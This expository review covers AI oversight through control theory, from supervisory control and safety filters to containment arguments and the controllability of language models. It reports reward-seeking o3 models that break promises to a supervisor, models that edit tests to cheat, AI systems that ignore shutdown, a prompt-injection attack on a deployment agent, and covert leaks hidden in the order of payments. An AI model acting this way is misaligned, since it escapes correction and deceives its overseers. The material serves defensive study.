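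The stable budget of 20 predicts the agent's spending exactly, but it may not be a good budget, since the agent spends twice what it would have spent with a budget of zero. In the runaway case, a supervisor who knew that the response was 1.2 could still control the agent by setting the budget at 5 every month, and the agent would spend 16 each time. Spending runs away because the supervisor keeps adjusting the budget to follow the agent's last response.

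*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) studies regulators that allow for the response when they choose a model. If ε is below γ/(2β) and the response meets one further condition, the problem has a single minimum that standard methods can find. Game theorists call such a regulator a Stackelberg leader because it moves first and takes the reply into account. Perdomo and colleagues apply their theorem to a bank whose applicants see its scoring rule and adjust their applications. Below the threshold, refitting brings the bank close to the leader's best choice, and the bank doesn't need to know what the adjustments cost the applicants.

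Refitting converges more easily when some of the data don't react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the sensitivity is then multiplied by the share of the data that responds. If a quarter of the shop's spending didn't respond to the budget, a response of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and the budgets would settle, though slowly. The regulator can also combine refitting with worst-case design. In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), it fits each new model to the most damaging distribution near the latest data, which also converges under suitable conditions.

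The sensitivity condition is the one an AI agent seems most likely to break. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee lapses if any of the three assumptions fails, and an abrupt response has no finite ε. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so repeated refitting makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar would happen with an agent that behaves well only while checks are frequent. The supervisor would cut back on checks after a good month, restore them when the agent misbehaved, and cut back again once its behavior improved.

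### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that, in one precise sense, a supervisor and an agent can't both succeed in anticipating each other.

Wolpert's "inference device" has a setup, which includes the question it must answer, and a yes-or-no conclusion. It infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees that the device correctly concludes whether the quantity has that value. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions.

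The proof assumes that a monitor and an agent can each infer the other's conclusion. To infer the agent's conclusion, the monitor needs one setup for the question "does the agent conclude yes?", under which its own conclusion always equals the agent's, and another for "does the agent conclude no?", under which its conclusion is always the opposite. The agent needs two such setups for the monitor. Distinguishability allows the monitor's "equal" setup to be combined with the agent's "opposite" setup, but then the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. The table of batches contains the same conflict, with one player trying to match and the other to mismatch.

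Two distinguishable devices can't infer each other, and by Wolpert's definition a device must infer a quantity to control it, so they can't control each other either. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, points out that these limits would apply even to devices more powerful than any ordinary computer, and even in a universe without chaos.

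The theorem allows inference in one direction, so a supervisor may predict an agent perfectly as long as the agent can't do the same to the supervisor. The proof gives no reason to expect the agent, rather than the supervisor, to be the one that can predict the other. The theorem also doesn't apply if their setups depend on each other, for example because the supervisor configures the agent.

The result also rules out only guaranteed success on every question. Wolpert gives a probabilistic version for devices that each have two setups, equally likely and independent. On a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can therefore reach 1/2, which means being right three times out of four, by answering one of the two questions perfectly and guessing at the other. Anyone who knows for certain whether the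 agent will conclude yes also knows whether it will conclude no, so the limit comes largely from requiring the device's own conclusion to fit both forms of the question. Wolpert acknowledges that many of the results depend on the need to answer several questions.

A prediction can also remain correct when the agent it describes knows about it. Wolpert says adaptive control theory refutes an older claim to the contrary. The shop's budget is a simple counterexample to that claim, since the agent reads a forecast that it will spend 20 and then spends 20.

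### Models that respond to their grader

How much trained models react to whatever evaluates them is an empirical question. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

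Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding habit, such as a particular way of building lists, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write different code, and the size of the difference measures what the researchers call reward-seeking. The researchers tried to describe each party's preferences without describing how AI models behave, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They did not use the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognized such prompts as tests and picked answers to look good.

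The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the models tended to side with the grader more as the run went on, averaged across 14 coding tests. Their preferences among users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

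Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then received a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

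The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Two of these, trained by the nonprofit Redwood Research, cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

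The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The effects may differ in size in released models, which do get safety training. Still, the late version of o3 is a clear case of Lucas's critique. An evaluator who measured its rate of broken promises at 9 percent would have measured its behaviour under one belief about the grader, and that figure would not reliably predict its behaviour under a different belief.

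The developers can use the same sensitivity to make the model more honest. Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy at 87 percent, so the belief that honesty is rewarded removed most of the dishonesty. This works only where the model believes it is being graded and the grader can tell honest work from work that looks honest.

### Agents with a reason to ask

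An agent that responds to its supervisor can also cooperate with it. If the refund agent's goal were to help the supervisor find a doubtful refund, it would put that refund in whichever batch the supervisor was about to check. Both would then benefit from the agent acting after the supervisor had chosen a batch.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, analyze a cooperative case of this kind. At each step an agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), and at the same moment a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace the agent's action, or shut the agent down, only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. The proof has two conditions:

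- The game has a potential, a single score that tracks both players' interests. When either player alone changes strategy, that player's own value changes by exactly as much as the score.
- Asking is a burden. The part of the human's value that the score leaves out does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

Under the first condition, the agent's gain equals the rise in the score. The human's value changes by that rise plus a term that is never negative under the second condition.

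The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. The result is then nearly trivial, since whatever helps one helps the other, but the design is usable. In one experiment, the shared reward subtracted 50 for each unsafe action, 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing, and a small amount for each step. The agent had learned a fixed route across a grid before lava was added. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The two learned separately, and within 2,500 rounds of training unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero. Each player intervened on 28 percent of steps, down from about half.

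Overman and Bayati also trained pairs of language models on 144 office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, such as an order to place a first trade without saying how much to trade. The models learned to ask and to oversee mainly at the risky steps. A language model played the human here too, so the experiment doesn't show how real supervisors would behave.

The guarantee weakens quickly as interests diverge. Suppose each player's reward also has a private part of at most κ per step, and each step counts d times as much as the one before. An agent that gains by playing can then cost the human up to

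4κ/(1 − d).

With κ = 0.1 (the penalty for one question) and d = 0.99, the bound is 40, which is most of the penalty for stepping into lava. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small difference in interests can add up over a long task. Writing a shared reward also does not by itself make the agent care about it, as the late version of o3 suggests.

Overman and Bayati gave the human no way to override an agent that chooses to play, so that they could isolate the incentives that lead an agent to defer. A supervisor who can't count on those incentives must be able to block actions the agent never asked about.

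## Restricting an agent without modelling it

An overseer can restrict an agent without modelling it, just as a bank can put a daily cap on a cash card without knowing what the cardholder wants to buy. This avoids many of the limits described so far, because those limits apply to regulators that have to steer a system they know too little about or observe too late. Blocking actions also reduces the variety the overseer has to handle. But blocking can enforce only some rules, and a theory from the 1980s gives the exact conditions a rule must meet.

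### Events a supervisor can block and see

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for systems that move from one event to the next, such as production lines and communication protocols. A supervisor can block only certain events, and at each point it decides which of these to block based on the events it has seen. Any of the remaining possible events can then occur. The theory therefore requires a list of what the system could do next at each point, but not a model of how the system selects among those options.

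Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and four kinds of event can occur. The agent starts payments through a gateway that the shop controls, but the bank settles each payment once it has started. The shop can switch off the agent's mailbox but keeps no record of outgoing mail. The agent can also edit claim records at any time, and nobody logs the edits.

| Event | Can the supervisor block it? | Can the supervisor see it? |
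|---|---|---|
| Start a payment | yes | yes |
| Bank settles a payment | no | yes |
| Send an email | yes | no |
| Edit a claim record | no | no |

Let L be the set of all event sequences that could occur, and K the set of those that a rule allows. If K contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, state the two conditions formally. In slightly simpler terms:

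- K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every event e that the supervisor can't block, either e cannot follow s or the longer sequence se is also in K. In other words, an unblockable event never breaks the rule.
- K is observable if, whenever two sequences in K look the same to the supervisor and a blockable event could follow both, the rule allows that event after both or after neither.

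Tong and Cai (2026) explain in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* that a supervisor that permits exactly the sequences in K exists if and only if K is both controllable and observable. They also note that neither condition implies the other, and the refund agent shows why.

| Rule | Controllable? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one payment | yes | yes |
| No email after a payment | yes | yes |
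| A payment may start but must never settle | no | yes |
| No payment after a record edit | yes | no |

The supervisor enforces "at most one payment" by blocking the gateway once it has seen a payment. It can also enforce "no email after a payment" without seeing emails, because it sees the payment and can then switch off the mailbox. The rule against settlement fails because the bank may settle any payment that has started. The rule about record edits fails because the supervisor cannot see whether the agent has edited a record, yet it would have to block payments in one case and allow them in the other.

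The shop can fix both failures by changing the agent's surroundings. If the bank holds each payment until the shop releases it, the supervisor can block settlement. A log would let the supervisor see the edits. Without these changes, the shop has to adopt a stricter rule, such as no payments at all.

When the supervisor sees every event, one of the stricter rules it can enforce always allows everything the others allow. When some events are hidden, there may be no such rule. For example, if the rule is "no payment after an email", the shop can enforce it by keeping the mailbox off and allowing payments, or by blocking payments and allowing emails. It can't enforce a rule that allows everything either option allows, because it can't tell whether the agent has sent an email. The shop therefore has to decide whether it needs emails or payments more.

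Tong and Cai study supervisors that can also force an event to happen before any other. A supervisor that could force a cancellation before the bank settles a payment could keep the payment from settling. This assumes that the forced event comes first, and any delay in stopping the agent makes that assumption less likely to hold.

### A gate between a language model and its tools

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) apply this theory to language models that use software tools. Their main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and deploys the result. An attacker edits the description of the problem the agent must fix, hiding in it an instruction to deploy immediately. This is called prompt injection. A rule in the model's instructions gives weak protection, because the rule is only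 text and the attacker can add text to the same context.

Gu and Zhu treat the model as an untrusted proposer. The model can only request actions, and a separate program carries out a request if and only if it passes four checks:

1. The request matches an action that this agent can take.
2. A validator accepts the details, for instance because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The preconditions of the action hold at this moment.
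4. A supervisor, computed in advance by Ramadge and Wonham's method, permits the action.

To keep track of preconditions, the program uses a Petri net, a diagram in which marks move between places. A person's approval adds a mark to one place, and a deployment uses it up. If there are no approvals at the start, then

unspent approvals = approvals given − deployments made ≥ 0,

so the agent can never deploy more often than people have approved. An ordinary "approved" flag doesn't give this guarantee, because an agent could use it twice. The program refuses a request whose marks are missing, however persuasive its wording.

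The designers compute the supervisor by working backwards from the forbidden states, such as one in which a release has gone live during a freeze. They remove these states, then remove every state from which an event the supervisor can't block leads to a removed state, and repeat this step until nothing changes. They also remove states from which the agent could never finish or hand over its task. The supervisor then allows every action that leads to a remaining state. The result is safe for every possible sequence of requests, so the designers don't need to know how the model works or whether someone has hijacked it.

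The proof is about the net. Gu and Zhu need four assumptions to extend it to the running system, and they show that all four are necessary.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The net's starting state matches reality. | It contains an approval that no person gave. |
| Each real step matches the step recorded in the net. | The interface treats deleting the live database as deleting a test copy. |
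| Every state that the net counts as safe really is safe. | The designers left credential leaks off the list of forbidden states. |
| Nothing bypasses the program. | The agent calls the deployment service directly, or an incident freezes releases and the program never receives the news. |

The calculation also revealed a flaw in how the example agent deploys. In the simplest design, a rollout goes live by itself once started. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, including during a rollout, and the supervisor can block neither the incident nor the rollout's completion. Every state with a rollout under way is therefore unsafe, so a safe supervisor can never let the agent deploy. Adding a separate "publish" step solves the problem, because the supervisor can refuse to publish during a freeze. With this step, 30 of the 32 possible states are safe and the agent can do its job.

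The shop's settlement problem has the same cause and remedy, since a payment hold is also a step that the supervisor can refuse after the process has begun. Gu and Zhu found the flaw without any data on how a language model behaves. But the calculation depends on an accurate list of the events that the supervisor cannot block. When they wrongly assumed that the supervisor could stop a rollout halfway and that freezes eventually end, the one-step design passed.

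They tested the four checks in simulation, with a script in place of a live model and 10,000 runs at each setting. The script sometimes followed an injected order to deploy and sometimes requested a legitimate action too early. No deployment without approval got through, which follows from the design. For comparison, they tried a classifier that blocks most malicious requests. Even without injections, about 15 percent of runs ended in an unauthorized deployment, because the classifier didn't block requests that were merely premature. It is less certain how a real model would react to refusals, since it might give up where the script carried on.

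### When a model of the agent still helps

An agent may try again after a refusal, and each attempt takes time and money. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive safe supervisor can be far more disruptive than a stricter one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to propose a direct route to its goal or a detour. The detour is safe in itself, but once the agent takes it, an injected instruction makes the agent propose a forbidden action 99 times out of 100. Completing the task takes an average of 51 model calls if the supervisor allows the detour, with most of the proposals refused, and an average of two if it refuses the detour.

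To find the better supervisor, the designers have to estimate how often the agent will propose each action. They need this model of the agent only for efficiency. If it is wrong, the agent may waste many calls, but it stays safe because every supervisor the designers can choose from blocks all the dangerous actions. The estimate also assumes that a refusal doesn't change these frequencies, which may be false for a language model.

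### Harm through permitted actions

The guarantee covers which actions happen, in what order and how often. It doesn't cover what is inside them. Gu and Zhu list several harms that can get through:

- A permitted change to the software may contain a hidden backdoor.
- A permitted message may go to a recipient whom the attacker chose, or carry a secret in its text.
- A person may approve something malicious without noticing.

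The validator is supposed to catch bad contents, but Gu and Zhu don't analyze it. Their method limits a hijacked model to the actions the workflow allows at that moment, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking. This is substantial protection for an agent that deploys software or pays refunds. It offers much less for an agent that mainly produces text for people to read and act on, because nearly all the possible harm is in the contents.

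### Safety filters and viable sets

Refusing an agent's action or pressing its stop button is not always safe, for instance when a car is heading for an obstacle. Engineers therefore use safety filters, which let an agent act freely until its next action would make it impossible to guarantee a safe outcome, and then substitute a safe action.

Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed an influential version of this approach, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complicated controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller cannot recover. Engineers therefore have to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

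The viable set is the largest region within which any controller could keep the system. It contains every state from which some choice of actions can keep the system acceptable forever. If an agent also acts on the system, the controller must be able to keep the system acceptable whatever the agent does, as in the worst-case games described earlier.

Suppose x is the distance of some quantity from its target, u is the regulator's push and a is the agent's:

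xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + aₜ.

Without any pushes, deviations grow by 20 percent per step. The regulator can push by at most 0.3 in either direction and the agent by at most 0.2. At x = 0.5, the deviation grows to 0.6, the agent can raise it to 0.8, and the regulator can bring it back to 0.5. At x = 0.6, the same sequence ends at 0.62, then 0.644, and the deviation keeps growing. In general, the regulator can hold any deviation up to

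(0.3 − 0.2) / (1.2 − 1) = 0.5

whatever the agent does. It only has to measure x and push back against it, as hard as necessary up to its limit.

A filter that can also interfere with the agent's own push does better.

| Regulator's power over the agent's push | Largest deviation it can hold |
|---|---|
| Can only push back | 0.5 |
| Can block the agent's push | 1.5 |
| Can replace the agent's push with its own choice | 2.5 |

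At a deviation of 1, a regulator that can block the agent's actions can still keep the system safe, but one that can only counteract them cannot if the agent keeps pushing the system the wrong way. This is a reason to put the filter between the agent and the world, where it can stop an action before it takes effect.

Like other worst-case designs, this one needs no model of the agent's goals, but it needs a model of everything else. If deviations really grew by 30 percent per step, a regulator that could only push back would hold deviations of at most 0.33. If it relied on the figure of 0.5, it could let the deviation reach 0.4 and would then be unable to guarantee recovery. The bound on the agent's power is just as important. An agent that could push by 0.3 could cancel the regulator's push entirely, and no deviation above zero would be safe. Overseers can sometimes secure such a bound,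 for instance by asking a bank to enforce a spending limit. It is much harder to bound what an agent can achieve by persuading people or finding flaws in software.

### A learned filter for language models

For most tasks that language models perform, nobody can write down an equation like the one above. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to act as a safety filter instead. They first define a margin ℓ, which measures how far the world is from failure. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state is then

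V = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ ),

which is the closest the system ever comes to failure if the agent does its best to avoid it. States with V of zero or more are safe. The filter learns to estimate this value from simulated outcomes, and it learns a recovery policy at the same time. Once trained, it can supervise other language models without access to their internal workings.

In the main experiment, a model steered a simulated car around obstacles using a written description of the scene. The table compares how well several guardrails steered the car on their own.

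| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, the filter by Pandya and colleagues | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter that had access to the true state, although ReGuard received only text. It correctly classified 99 percent of the actions from which it could still recover, but only 56 percent of those from which it could not. It therefore tended to overestimate its ability to rescue the car, which is the more dangerous mistake for a filter.

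Pandya and colleagues also let the filter intervene only when it predicted that another model was about to make failure unavoidable. This raised the share of safe arrivals for every model the filter supervised. A guardrail that could only stop the car did not, and pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly helped. It had learned to detect actions that lead to a crash on the next step, when it was often too late to steer away. A monitor therefore needs to predict whether the recovery policy can still avoid failure.

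In another test, the filter could only give spoken-style advice to a language model playing a human driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, and the filter intervened on 72 percent of steps. In a shopping test with a $50 budget, the filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did equally well with no extra training.

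These results support the approach, but they aren't guarantees. A car that crashes in 19 percent of trials is not safe by any ordinary standard, and the formula for V guarantees safety only if the filter computes V correctly. The models in these tests are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Pandya and colleagues note that training needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, and better models alone won't remove this limitation. A shop can simulate a cart total, but it would struggle to simulate every way an agent's emails might mislead a customer. The filter also works for only one fixed definition of failure.

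### The argument from undecidability

A more sweeping objection holds that no method of restriction could be reliable, because nobody can compute what a sufficiently capable program will do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give the best-known version. Their argument has four premises:

1. To contain an AI is to stop it from acting when it would harm people, and to let it act otherwise.
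2. This requires a procedure that decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
3. A superintelligent machine could run any program at all, on input as complex as the state of the world.
4. No procedure can decide this question correctly for every program and input.

They conclude that containment is impossible to compute.

The premise that no general procedure can tell whether a program will harm people is a theorem with a short proof. Suppose a procedure called Harm always answered this question correctly. For any program T and any input to it, we could write a new program that first runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every T and every input,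 so Harm can't exist.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, disputes the assumption that people will build a superintelligent machine that can run any program. Developers could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs, and no task that people care about seems to require one that does. A theorem about arbitrary programs also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved the correctness of much larger programs, including an operating system. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice, and nobody has built a large language model so that its behaviour would be easy to verify.

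The definition of containment is also strict, since a strategy must let the machine act whenever it would do no harm. A switch that always stays off prevents all harm from the machine's actions, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless ones. If overseers accept some unnecessary refusals, the theorem no longer applies. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions are possible but say that the error rate must stay above zero. They don't require an even split between missed harms and false alarms, so a cautious overseer can try to make nearly all the errors false alarms. How useful the machine would then be is a practical question outside computability theory.

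### Haider's five constraints

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines undecidability with four other arguments against "complete control", which Haider defines as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every situation. A supervisor at a gate aims only to enforce the safety requirements. It can guarantee that the agent never deploys without approval, even if it cannot predict what the agent will request next.

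The argument from incompleteness starts from orders such as "disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This limits what anyone can coherently command, but it doesn't apply to a gate that blocks actions, because the gate gives the agent no commands.

Haider argues from indeterminacy that nobody can write down all of morality as rules. This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants the agent to make good moral choices in unforeseen situations. It is less of a problem for the rule "one deployment per approval", which someone can write down exactly, though a person still has to judge whether the rule is good.

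The argument from unverifiability uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic implying that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Haider applies it to an AI trying to prove that a more powerful successor will be safe. A supervisor doesn't need such a proof about the agent, because the supervisor's guarantee holds for every request the agent could make. The theorem would become relevant if people let the agent design and certify its own supervisor.

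The argument from incorrigibility is more troubling. Haider cites theoretical work and simulations in which AI systems ignore shutdown commands when their reward functions don't give them enough reason to obey. A gate can work without the agent's obedience, but only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent with an incentive to avoid shutdown also has an incentive to bypass the gate, so the argument gives reason to doubt the assumption that nothing does. It doesn't prove that the agent must succeed, which depends on the agent's abilities and the quality of the computer security.

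Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and putting effort into monitoring, human oversight and partial verification. This advice fits well with supervisory control, even if the impossibility proof doesn't apply there.

### Enforcing a rule on a single run

The weakest of the four premises is that containment requires deciding in advance whether a program will do harm. An overseer could instead watch the program run and stop it just before a forbidden step. The program in the proof runs T and then does something harmful. If T never finishes, the program never reaches the harmful step, and if T does finish, the overseer blocks that step. The overseer can therefore contain the program without determining whether T finishes.

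Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. It sees only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and its only response is to stop the program. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it.
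- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they say that some bad thing never happens.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a file | yes | The monitor can stop the program before it sends the message. |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets the service | no | However long the delay, the service might still come. |
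| Nobody waits more than a minute for a resource | no | The monitor can stop the program but not the clock. |
| No information passes from one variable to another | no | The answer depends on what would have happened in other runs. |

The one-minute limit is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because the monitor can only detect the passage of time, not block it. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the rule isn't controllable. Schneider notes that a limit on the number of program steps would be enforceable, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Monitors that can insert actions as well as block them can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, much as a supervisor can enforce more rules if it can force events.

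For the refund agent, this means a monitor can guarantee that no payment goes out without approval, but not that every honest customer eventually gets a refund. The agent's usefulness therefore has to come from its design and training. Monitors are also easy to combine. If one enforces the spending cap and another the approval rule, the agent has to satisfy both, and engineers can check each monitor separately.

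Schneider's conditions for the monitor resemble Gu and Zhu's assumptions. The monitor must see every relevant step and be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and that whoever writes the rule has to identify them all. A more capable agent may find one that the rule's writer missed.

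The proof of undecidability makes restricting an agent look easier than it is, because it represents harm as a single labelled operation. Real harm often consists of steps that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose a refund agent may pay ten valid claims in any order. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so its choice can carry almost 22 bits, enough to reveal a customer's six-digit security code to anyone who can watch the payments arrive. Every payment is legitimate, and the run breaks no rule. A monitor can't enforce "reveal nothing" directly, but it can close this channel by enforcing a stricter rule that claims must be paid in the order they arrived.

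## Testing language models for controllability and observability

A monitor can block an agent's payments even if it cannot make the agent do anything in particular. Overseers often also want to steer the agent towards good work and find out what is going on inside it. Control theory has an exact notion for each. A system is controllable if a sequence of inputs can bring it to any chosen state, and observable if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can work out its internal state. Since 2023, researchers have applied both notions to language models.

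### Kalman's tests

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman found simple tests of both properties for linear systems. Suppose a heater changes the temperature b of a boiler by u degrees each hour, and the boiler warms a room at temperature r. If we measure both temperatures from a common starting point and ignore heat loss,

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + uₜ and rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + cbₜ.

If both start at zero, after two hours the boiler is at u₀ + u₁ and the room is at cu₀. A regulator can therefore produce any pair of temperatures by choosing u₀ to set the room's temperature and then u₁ to set the boiler's. A thermometer in the room is also enough to find the boiler's temperature, because the room warms by cb each hour. If c is zero, the regulator can't affect the room, and the thermometer can't be used to find the boiler's temperature.

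Kalman's test extends this to any number of variables. The engineer lists the effect of one unit of input after one step, after two steps and so on. In this example, the effects are (1, 0) and (1, c). The system is controllable if the number of independent effects in the list, called the rank, equals the number of variables. The engineer tests observability with a similar list of measurements.

A regulator can bring a controllable system to any state but may be unable to hold it there. With c = 0.5, for example, the regulator can bring the boiler to 10 and the room to 5, but an hour later the room will be at 10 whatever the regulator does.

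### A language model as a dynamical system

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) treats the context window, which holds the most recent tokens, as the state of this system. The user's tokens are the input and the model's tokens are the output. The trained weights stay fixed and determine how one state leads to the next.

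Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used a similar description in *What's the Magic Word?* and listed three ways that language models differ from the systems engineers usually study. Tokens are discrete, while temperatures vary smoothly. The state gets longer with every token. At each step, either the user or the model writes the next token, whereas a heater and a cold night act on a room at the same time.

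Kalman's tests require states that can be added and scaled, which is not possible with words. Mathematicians have extended the tests to nonlinear systems, but Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* that the extensions assume a smoothness that language models lack. For discrete states, the remaining option is to search through the possibilities. A window of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^4000 possible states, which is too many to search.

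The tests do apply, with reservations, to a less common kind of language model. In their review *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) describe Mamba, which keeps a numerical memory and updates it by equations much like those for the boiler. One variant arranges the equations so that the memory passes Kalman's test for controllability. But Mamba's coefficients change with its input, which complicates the analysis, and full control of the memory would not give full control of what the text says.

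### The first results

Soatto and colleagues asked whether a user can steer a language model to any state. Almost all token sequences are gibberish, so they considered only "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. Because the model picks tokens at random, a well-trained one can produce any of these sentences with some small probability. They therefore called a model controllable only if a suitable prompt makes it almost certain to produce whichever of these sentences the user chooses.

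Soatto and colleagues proved a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens. The necessary condition is that a user can get any next token from the model by changing the earlier part of the context, whatever the most recent tokens are. The sufficient condition is that changing a single token, with everything else fixed, produces each possible next token exactly once. This second condition is very strong. If the context ends with "The capital of France is", changing one earlier word would have to be able to produce any word. Soatto and colleagues postulated that well-trained models have properties of this kind, and their conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on that postulate.

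Bhargava and colleagues dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences, which they thought made the result hard to use. They also proved a limit for self-attention, the component that moves information between tokens. For each token, self-attention forms a weighted average of contributions from the whole context. Suppose some of the text is fixed and the user adds k prompt tokens. If g is the total weight of the fixed text and h that of the prompt, the output is

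(gX + hU) / (g + h),

where X is the output without a prompt and U is the prompt's average contribution. Both are lists of numbers, so each has a direction as well as a size. To produce a desired output, the prompt has to cancel the part of X at right angles to it. Call the size of this part X⊥. Each prompt token has a weight of at most w and a contribution of at most v. No prompt of k tokens can therefore succeed if

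gX⊥ > kwv.

For example, if gX⊥ is 60 and wv is 10, the prompt needs at least six tokens. The theorem covers one attention layer, but a model has many layers with other components between them, so the theorem doesn't identify any sentence that a whole model cannot produce.

Their experiments used whole models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b) but tried to control only the next token. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the most likely to come next.

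| Chosen next token | Share the search could reach |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next in Wikipedia | over 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model rated most likely | at least 85% |
| One picked at random from the whole vocabulary | 46% (Falcon-7b only) |

The true shares may be higher, because the search can miss prompts that work. Among the random targets that the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

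These figures make steering look easier than it is for a supervisor, because the search found a separate prompt for each passage after the passage was known. A shop that writes instructions for its refund agent needs one prompt that works for every email the agent will receive.

Later work has taken two directions. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies whether networks are surjective, meaning that every output has some input that produces it. It examines one building block at a time, because a chain of surjective blocks is itself surjective. But its methods are for continuous spaces, and a user who types a prompt can choose only among discrete tokens. The other direction is to measure how well people can steer models by asking.

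### Measuring what a request can achieve

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treated a conversation as a control loop. In one task, a tester asks a model for a text with a formality of, say, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate program scores the reply. If the score is off, an automatic message states the requested and actual scores and asks the model to try again, for up to five turns. A value belongs to the controllable set if inputs can bring the model to it from at least 90 percent of starting contexts. (The tester chooses this percentage, and for continuous scales a margin of error.)

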